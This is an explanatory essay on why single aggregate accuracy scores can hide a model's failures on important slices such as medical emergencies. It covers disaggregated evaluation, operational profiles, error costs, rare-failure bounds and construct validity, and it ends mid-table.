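# Why single reliability numbers mislead when judging whether a model is trustworthy

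## What a reliability number measures and what it averages over

People who build, sell or choose AI systems often sum up a system's quality in one figure, such as "92% accurate". This figure is an aggregate score, which averages a model's results over all the cases in a test. Organisations now use language models (systems that produce text in reply to text) for work in which a wrong answer can injure someone or cost them money, so it matters what the score does and does not measure.

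A score of 92% alone doesn't show whether a model is right about 92% of the time on every kind of question, or almost perfect on common questions but poor on a rare kind where mistakes do the most harm.

### How a score is made

A score needs a set of test cases, a rule for marking the answers and a way to average the marks. A standard set of cases with its marking rule is called a benchmark. Evaluators often report a benchmark result as a single figure, the proportion of correct outputs across all items, according to *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

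Whoever produces a reliability number has to choose the cases, the scoring rule and how to average the results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, describes its choices in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests. One has 657 office tasks in simulated business software. A model gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail, meaning a condition it was supposed to leave intact. Otherwise it gets the percentage of the task's objectives that it completed. Another test has 3,000 factual questions and gives separate credit for right answers and for not making answers up. The firm averages the results over four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. If it weighted coding at 40%, every model's index value could change without any change in the models.

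The choice of cases raises a further question: what is the score about? NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions actually in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two call for different calculations, and generalized accuracy carries a wider margin of error because the test questions are themselves only a sample. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, give the definition that machine-learning researchers work with. For a model $f$, and cases that each consist of an input $X$ and a correct label $Y$,

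$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,f(X)=Y\,].$$

Accuracy is the probability that the model gets a case right when the case is drawn at random from the distribution $P$. It therefore depends on the population of cases that $P$ describes, and a hospital's patients may be a different population from the one the test-makers sampled.

### Accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on a given set of cases. Reliability is how dependably a system does what its users want under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, gives the standard definition, under which a reliable item performs as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

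Some researchers define reliability more narrowly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, count a question as reliable for a model only if the model answers it correctly in every wording they tried. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They treat all four as independent of capability. In their view, a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within the range of conditions it is meant for. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that handles opening hours and repeat prescriptions and passes everything else to the pharmacist would do badly on a broad medical exam, but the staff could still depend on it.

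Trustworthiness is a judgment about relying on a system for a given purpose. Philosophers often describe trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) applies this to AI, with the user as A, the model as B and the delegated task as X. A statement of trust is incomplete without X. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls X a contract and distinguishes trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the model's capability of keeping the contract. It adds that the contract holds in a context. For example, a model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on unusual ones. Someone must judge which contract matters and how well the model needs to keep it, which is why NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to people.

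Jacovi and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a model with poor overall accuracy can still be trusted on some cases. The model sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip, so it seems nobody should trust it. But suppose its errors follow a pattern, so that it is much more likely to be right for some sub-populations than for others. A user who learns the pattern can rely on the model for the people it handles well, even though its accuracy has not changed. The user needed a way to tell the good cases from the bad ones, which a higher average accuracy would not have provided.

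### The weighted average

A subset of cases that share a property is a slice. The property may be a subject, a wording, a group of people or a level of harm. If every case falls into exactly one slice, the overall accuracy is

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{k} w_k\, a_k,$$

where $w_k$ is slice $k$'s share of the cases and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy within that slice. The shares add up to 1. This is arithmetic, and it holds for any test and any way of cutting the cases up.

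In an invented example of the formula, two medical-advice assistants, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions: 700 routine, 250 about drug dosing and 50 about emergencies.

| Slice | Questions | A: accuracy (right answers) | B: accuracy (right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 97% (679) | 93% (651) |
| Drug dosing | 250 | 86% (215) | 86% (215) |
| Emergencies | 50 | 60% (30) | 90% (45) |
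| **All** | **1,000** | **92.4% (924)** | **91.1% (911)** |

Assistant A has the better score, but it gets 20 of the 50 emergencies wrong, while B gets 5 wrong. An error such as telling a person with crushing chest pain to book an appointment next week is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires.

A leads by 4 percentage points on routine questions, which make up 70% of the test, so this lead adds 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 points to its overall advantage. B leads by 30 points on emergencies, but these are only 5% of the test, so they reduce A's advantage by just 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. A therefore finishes 1.3 points ahead. Emergencies can change the total by at most 5 points, so a model that failed all of them could still score 95%.

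The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting results separately for each slice, as the first three rows of the table do. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term specifically for groups of people and gives a more extreme example, in which a system scores 90% on a test by being right about all 90 people from one group and wrong about all 10 from another. The same reasoning applies to any other slice. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) extends it to comparisons between people and machines, where the level of detail can change the answer to whether doctors or a diagnostic system are more reliable.

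The weights need as much scrutiny as the accuracies. A test's weights reflect how many questions of each sort its makers included, but the weights that matter in use are the deployment mix, the proportions in which the slices actually occur (software engineers call it the operational profile). When that mix changes, so does the overall figure. Some evaluators try to account for the mix. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, finance and medicine, with each capability weighted by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. This improves on equal weights, but weighting by frequency ignores how much harm different errors do. Avoiding fabrication counts for 15% of the legal index but 10% of the healthcare one, even though fabrications in healthcare include made-up drug doses.

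There is also no single correct way to group questions when measuring accuracy. A question in Spanish about a toddler's paracetamol dose belongs with dosing questions, questions about children and questions in Spanish, and an assistant's accuracy may differ across the three groups. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) draws on Hans Reichenbach's 1949 observation that one event fits many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". The paper argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities rather than discover them. Whoever deploys the assistant still has to choose the groups, and should base that choice on the decision they need to make.

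### Where reliability varies

Subject and difficulty are the most familiar sources of variation in reliability. An assistant that plans a week's dinners without mistakes may miscalculate the tax on a rented-out flat. Even within tax, it may complete a simple return correctly but make mistakes on a complicated one.

A model's reliability can also depend on how a question is worded. Faghih and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", two formulations of one question with the same correct answer. Most benchmarks use only one of the many formulations that the public uses for each question.

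A single reliability number can also hide differences between repeated runs of the same task. A traveller who asks an assistant whether she needs a visa may get a yes in the morning and a no to the same question in the afternoon. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists whether repeated runs give the same outcome among the basic questions that average accuracy leaves open. Suppose one model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, while another has an even chance of succeeding on every task each time. Both average 50%, but only the first is consistent enough for users to learn which tasks to give it.

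Errors also differ in severity, which is how much harm they do. A marking rule that counts a dictation program's wrong words treats writing "there" for "their" the same as dropping the "not" from "do not take with alcohol".

Finally, results vary by group and setting. A voice assistant may understand one speaker easily but struggle with her neighbour's accent, or work in a quiet kitchen but fail in a car with the windows down. Responsible AI Tracker's *Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, the documentation of a tool for comparing models on subsets of the data, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise objects in darkness and snow.

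Users could check a model's doubtful answers and accept the rest if its stated confidence had two properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. If assistant A gave 92% confidence for every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 questions, but its confidence would not help users find the 20 bad emergency answers. Like average accuracy, calibration averaged over a whole test can hide such failures.

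A deployer ultimately needs a trust profile, which records for each slice how well a system performs, how sure the tester is, and what use is therefore allowed. In philosophy, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) uses a similar term, "trustworthiness profile", for the capabilities a system must uphold over time and how effectively it maintains them.

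### Why people want one number all the same

The first reason for using a single number is to compare many models across many benchmarks. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best models approach full marks, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single scale for comparing old and new models. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically), and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, so an aggregate score gives information about tests that nobody has run yet. But these correlations are between whole benchmarks, each already an average, so they don't show how a model does on a small part of one, such as the 50 emergencies.

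Buyers want a single number because they have to choose between models. VentureBeat reports that developers and enterprise buyers closely watch Artificial Analysis's rankings. The firm calls its index a more useful synthesis than any other metric, but concedes that it may not apply directly to every use. This limitation is becoming more important because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading models are now so close in capability that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and usefulness in practice.

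Rule-makers want a number so that they can set a threshold. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that commitments that take effect at a capability threshold rely on accurate evaluations. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pacing AI development through "common limits" that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI developer Anthropic, discusses the suggestion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The commitments and the proposed limits both concern how capable a model is, not how far anyone may rely on it for a particular job.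 A hospital that used one ranking to cut twenty candidates down to A and B would still need to check the emergency row before it let either of them answer patients.

Researchers have gathered evidence in different ways on whether real systems resemble assistant A. Some use statistical arguments to work out what follows from averaging alone. Reviewers examine how people build tests and whether the scores have construct validity, meaning that they support claims about the ability the tests are said to measure. Other researchers re-analyse test results by subject and difficulty, reword questions, run the same task many times, or grade errors by the harm they would do. Auditors compare results across groups of people and sites, and experimenters give models to users and observe when the users rely on the models' advice.

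## What statistics shows about averages

Assistant A scored 92.4% and assistant B 91.1% on a test in which 70% of the questions were routine, 25% were about drug dosing and 5% were emergencies. Suppose a hospital wants one of them for its night line, where people tend to call because something has gone wrong. The mix there is 40% routine, 40% dosing and 20% emergencies. If each assistant is as accurate within each slice as it was in the test, the weighted average gives

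$$\begin{aligned}\text{A: }& 0.40\times 97 + 0.40\times 86 + 0.20\times 60 = 85.2\%\\ \text{B: }& 0.40\times 93 + 0.40\times 86 + 0.20\times 90 = 89.6\%.\end{aligned}$$

A was 1.3 points ahead and is now 4.4 points behind, although neither assistant has changed.

A less extreme mix would also reverse the ranking. The assistants tie on dosing, so the other two slices determine which one scores higher. A leads by 4 points on routine questions and trails by 30 on emergencies, so it scores higher overall only when there are more than 7.5 routine questions for every emergency, and the test had 14. If dosing stays at 25% of the questions, B overtakes A once emergencies exceed about 9%.

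An average always lies between the worst slice and the best one. Depending on the mix, A's overall accuracy could be anything from 60% to 97%, and B's anything from 86% to 93%. Reweighting corrects only the proportions, so if the night line's emergencies are also harder than the ones in the test, the 60% and 90% are wrong too, and somebody has to measure them again.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) have testers draw test cases in proportion to how often each operation occurs in use, which is called the operational profile. The testers record how long the program runs between failures and stop once they are as confident as they want to be that the failure rate is low enough. In slides on the method, Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone system,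 in which 18% of operations are voice calls that someone answers without a pager and 15% are fax calls.

Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. A count of known faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and two people who run the same program can have very different experiences of it.

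*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a given operational profile. A change of mix that lowers the average lowers this probability more. If questions are independent, A has a 45% chance of answering ten in a row correctly under the test's mix ($0.924^{10}$) and a 20% chance on the night line ($0.852^{10}$). B's chance falls only from 39% to 33%.

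In the same work, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were like those in the first set and the rest like those in the second, the user would see an accuracy of about 84%. If only 20% were like the first set, accuracy would be about 62%. These mixes are illustrative, like those in the study. Zhao points out that real usage profiles are hard to get, because important kinds of request may rarely appear in the logs and privacy rules limit what a developer can record.

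### Simpson's paradox

People often connect reversals of this kind with Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives Simpson's own figures for a medical treatment. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered, so the treatment looks useless. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The advantage disappears in the total because most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often, while most of the untreated were men.

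In Simpson's paradox, two options have different mixes of cases, so one can be better in every slice and still not be better overall. The night line differs because A and B answered the same questions, so the weights were the same for both. When two models answer the same mix of cases, a model that is better in every slice must also be better overall. The night line's ranking reversed because A and B are each better at different kinds of questions.

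The paradox can arise when a hospital compares assistants by their records in use. Suppose assistant C is one point more accurate than B in every slice, but the hospital uses C on the night line and B on the day line, which has the same mix of cases as the test. C's recorded accuracy will be 90.6% and B's 91.1%, so a manager who compares only the totals will keep the worse assistant. The hospital can avoid this by giving both assistants the same cases or by recomputing both records with one common mix. For the reversal between A and B, the remedy is to use the mix of cases from the place where the assistant will work.

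In simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, a true Simpson reversal occurs in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables, though real data are not random and people can group them in many ways. Losses that vanish in an average are probably more common. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The researchers found no such effect when they averaged over all contexts, but when they separated the contexts, they found significant declines in fairness in ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. They call this Simpson's paradox, but it is closer to the case of A and B, because other slices offset the declines.

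### When errors differ in cost

Accuracy also weights every error equally. Suppose instead that an error has a weight of 1 on a routine question, 5 on a dosing question and 100 in an emergency. The assistants' weighted errors on the original test then add up as follows.

| Slice | Cost per error | A: errors | A: cost | B: errors | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 49 |
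| Drug dosing | 5 | 35 | 175 | 35 | 175 |
| Emergencies | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
| **All** | | **76** | **2,196** | **89** | **724** |

B makes more errors than A, but they do a third as much harm in total. Although the 100 is invented, the ranking barely depends on it. A makes 28 fewer routine errors than B and 15 more emergency errors, so B does less harm whenever an emergency error is more than 28/15, or about 1.9, times as harmful as a routine one. Few people would put the ratio lower.

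The general formula combines costs with the mix. With $c_k$ for the cost of an error in slice $k$,

$$\text{expected cost per question} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k\,(1-a_k).$$

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends a measure of this type and notes that an evaluator can match expected use without rebuilding the test. The evaluator can keep the test's error rates and put the expected proportions into the formula. For the night line, this gives 8.3 units per question for A and 2.3 for B. The paper adds that the costs should usually be set by consulting experts in the task.

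*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that choosing the most accurate classifier amounts to minimising harm only if both kinds of error are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean a wrongful imprisonment is no worse than a wrongful release. The table has a related weakness, because it weights all errors within a slice equally. Sending a caller with indigestion to hospital and telling a caller with a heart attack to go back to bed are both emergency errors, but the second is far worse.

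### Failures too rare for a test to catch

Suppose now that a third assistant gets all 50 emergencies right. Its failure rate in the test is zero, but this doesn't mean that its true failure rate is. If it fails with probability $p$ on each emergency, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

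$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the approximation uses $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ for small $p$. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said that it works for $n$ above 30.

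For 50 emergencies the bound is 3/50, or 6%. An assistant that fails one emergency in 17 could therefore still have a perfect record in the emergency row. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 emergencies with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. If emergencies stay at 5% of the test, 30,000 emergencies require 600,000 questions in total. A tester can avoid needing that many by making emergencies a far larger share of the test than they are in use, then weighting the results back to the operational profile, a technique called importance sampling.

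A practical amount of testing can verify a modest reliability target. Zhao describes a customer-support assistant whose operator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. About 120 billing conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. If the test-makers wrote ten emergencies in five wordings each, and the assistant handles every wording of an emergency alike, the 50 questions amount to only ten trials. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26%. Conversations that share a user, a retrieved document or a fault in the service can also depend on one another, so a large number of test results can provide much less evidence than it seems to.

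*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using cautious upper bounds in later decisions can lead to bad choices. Suppose a hospital's old assistant failed in 20 of 500 emergencies, a rate of 4%, and a new one failed in none of 50. If the hospital treats the new assistant's 6% upper bound as its failure rate, it will keep the old one. But 6% is close to the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, and the likely rate is lower. The paper recommends using everything known about the new assistant and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

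For the strictest targets, testing alone cannot provide the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical equipment in airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This isn't an absurd thing to ask, since it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Now suppose that a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing and that the observer has no other knowledge of it. Their analysis gives

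$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, we would first have to observe the system working for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that might fill the gap and found each kind too weak. For example, if a developer's last ten systems all met the standard, and one starts from ignorance, the chance that the next system will meet it is only 11 in 12. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing.

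In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument after 20 years. They still held to it, but denied having set a numerical limit that applies to all systems. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the difficulty was now whether the test set-up and the marking could be trusted. The same holds for language models, which can answer 30,000 questions cheaply. If the answer key is wrong for 1 question in 1,000, then 30 marks are wrong, while an assistant that just meets the target of 1 error in 10,000 would make 3 errors, so the test would mostly measure mistakes in the answer key.

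### What the margin of error refers to

Even the ordinary margin of error on a benchmark score depends on whether the score stands for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST draws this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

The reason why the two have different margins is easiest to see with some notation. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gets question $i$ right on any one attempt, and let a tester ask $n$ questions $r$ times each. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, and the only source of chance is that the model may answer the same question differently each time. For generalized accuracy there is a second source, because the test-makers could have picked other questions. In standard sampling theory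 the squared standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nr}, \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nr},$$

where the bar means an average over questions. Repeating the questions shrinks the term with $r$ in it. Only new questions shrink the other one.

If A always gets the same 30 emergency questions right and the same 20 wrong, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 60%, with no uncertainty. Its accuracy on emergencies in general has a margin of about 14 points either way, because 50 questions are a small sample. The margin on A's overall 92.4% is less than 2 points. Disaggregated evaluation therefore produces wider margins, because each slice has fewer cases than the whole test.

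According to NIST, evaluators often fail to say whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider population of questions (generalized accuracy). The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives margins of error that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer who cares about new questions has no good evidence that one is better.

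Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Instead of only averaging marks, the analyst fits a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a population. When the assumptions hold, the margins of error are narrower. The method also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models. The question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so breaking down the results by those labels would have been a poor guide.

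A statistical method called a mixed model separates the variation in results between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the fallacies, but their results varied more from question to question.

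Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always solves the same 83 of 100 table problems and always fails the other 17, but has an 83% chance of answering any fallacy question correctly each time it is asked. If the user asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to 92% on the fallacies but stays at 83% on the tables, where it would help more to find out what the 17 failures have in common. On a measure that requires success on every one of several attempts, the score would fall below 83% on the fallacies and stay at 83% on the tables. The real tasks lie somewhere between these extremes, but a user can't tell from the 83% average which remedy to try.

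### Tasks with several right answers

Marking is another source of instability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic but lower for a request such as "write a short note of condolence", since many notes would do and the request does not determine which one the marker has in mind.

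Suppose a test question has several legitimate answers, but the grader accepts only an exact match with one of them, picked at random. Majumdar proves that models' scores on two independent runs of such a test cannot be perfectly correlated. Some of each score is luck, so the models' rankings can change between runs. A leaderboard that averages these scores with arithmetic scores may hide the noise, because the arithmetic scores are steady.

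The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a correlation of 0.999 would satisfy it and Majumdar does not say how large the effect is. The theorem also depends on the exact-match rule. Two programs can differ in every line and pass the same tests, so for code the problem largely goes away if the marker runs the program instead of comparing its text.

### When an average is enough

We can't tell from these arguments how large the differences between slices are in real models. The 30-point gap on emergencies is made up, and with a gap of 3 points A would still have come out ahead on the night line. The differences have to be measured, and some measurements are reassuring. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools for financial work, ranks 13 models by the plain average of nine measures. When the researchers rebalanced two groups of measures, or took the median instead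 of the mean, only one pair of models in the middle of the table changed places.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) cut each of five benchmarks down to the half of its questions that least favoured one family of models (such as Qwen or Llama) over others of similar ability, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. Only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families changed order. Among pairs that had been within one point of each other, 31–47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with a typical 11–25% when the researchers kept a random half. On the fifth, their selection reversed no more of these close pairs than a random one did. An average can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one quite dependably, but a lead of less than a point means little.

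The arithmetic does say when an average will carry over from a test to a new use. If a share $m$ of the cases moves from some slices to others, overall accuracy changes by at most

$$m \times (\text{accuracy in the best slice} - \text{accuracy in the worst slice}).$$

Between the test and the night line, 30% of the questions shift from one slice to another. B's scores vary by 7 points across slices, so its average can change by at most 2.1 points (it changes by 1.5). A's vary by 37 points, so its average can change by up to 11.1 (it changes by 7.2). B's 91.1% is therefore a fair summary for both places, but A's higher figure is not. An average is good enough if errors are about equally serious in every slice and either the mix is stable or scores differ little between slices. When choosing between two models, it is enough to know that one does at least as well as the other in every slice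 on the same cases. That model will do at least as well overall, whatever the mix and however serious errors are in each slice.

Applying either condition requires measuring the slices and choosing the right ones. B's 7-point span holds for the three slices in the table. If 50 of the 250 dosing questions are about children, and 25 of B's 35 dosing errors are among them, then B gets only 50% of the children's questions right but 95% of the other dosing questions, and its slices span 45 points.

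## Reviews of how benchmarks are built

The calculations for the night line assumed that the marks measured what the hospital cares about. But the test-makers may have copied the questions from a medical exam, where each patient comes with a tidy history and five possible answers. A real caller might say that her arm feels odd and ask whether she can take another ibuprofen. If the exam questions measure something else, neither reweighting nor a margin of error will fix the score. This would be a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is said to measure.

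### From psychological tests to benchmarks

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after serving on a committee that worked out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are easy to check. An employer who has job applicants manipulate blocks wants the scores to predict good work, and can wait to see whether they do. But nobody can observe "anxiety proneness" directly, so it takes a whole pattern of results to establish that a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but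 hardly at all with social class or career aims.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Assistant A's 92.4% could be good evidence that it knows textbook medicine but poor evidence that a hospital can leave it alone with patients. Messick described two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores also depend on something other than that ability. Students who read poorly score too low on a science exam written in difficult English, and a pupil who already knows the passage scores too high on a reading test. A language model may lose a mark for putting a right answer in the wrong format, or gain one because the question was in its training data (contamination).

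*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computing. One of its examples is software that US healthcare providers use to pick patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted costs. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such system picked were Black.

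The example also shows why "reliable" is a confusing word. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, a test is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone retakes it and nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the measure was unreliable in this sense. Software that predicts costs can give a patient the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark on which A scores 92.4% in every run is reliable in the psychometric sense, but A may still be unreliable with patients.

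*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examined the construct validity of benchmarks that researchers treated as tests of general ability, meaning whether they measured that ability. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had become a standard test of object recognition by computers, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The makers of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. Raji and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while judging whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat may require 99% or more. An average of the two accuracies would be hard to interpret.

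### Checking a claim about medical advice

Suppose A's developer cites the 92.4% and claims that "this model is reliable at medical advice". Psychologists would look for several kinds of evidence.

Content validity is how well the questions represent the full range of advice that people ask for. A test with nothing about pregnancy or mental health would not support the claim. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real use. A test can cover every illness and still lack ecological validity if each question supplies all the relevant facts, because real patients leave many of them out until somebody asks.

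Convergent validity means the scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well on this test should also do well when, for example, doctors grade their advice. Discriminant validity means the scores do not track abilities the test isn't supposed to measure. If the test ranked models in the same order as a multiple-choice history quiz, it might be measuring exam technique or general ability. Predictive validity means the scores forecast later results, such as the quality of a model's advice to next month's callers. This is the most useful evidence for a hospital, and the hardest to get before deployment.

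In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared models' accuracy on MedQA, a widely used set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, with their accuracy on patient records. They matched each question to ten records from a large academic medical centre in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the drug or diagnosis that was the correct exam answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 71% on the exam and 28% on the records, while Meta's Llama 3 got 54% and 48%. Across the seven models in the published results, the rank correlation between the two accuracies works out at about zero.

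Alaa and colleagues also calculated how often a model was right about a patient when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. They conclude that this adds little to knowing the model's overall accuracy on the records. That is true of GPT-4 (29% after a correct exam answer, 28% overall), but the figures for the specialised model Orpomed are 38% and 24%, so a correct exam answer was informative in its case. The study covers only one medical centre and a few models, all now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. The study is better evidence that hospitals can run such a check than of how today's models would perform.

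MedQA's content was also unrepresentative, with too many questions about diagnosis, too few about treatment, and patient descriptions that contained far fewer medical concepts than real notes. The licensing exam can still be a good test for doctors, whose scores researchers have compared with their later professional success, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for a language model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) likewise describes such tests as an early signal that captures factual recall more than practical usefulness.

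### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers build benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model screened out all but 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers claimed.

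Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. On average, they agreed 68% of the time and had a kappa of 0.52 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). That is moderate agreement overall, but it was much lower on several of the questions behind the best-known findings.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those that give one | 49% |
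| Ability is a composite of several others | 61.2% | 59% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 32% |
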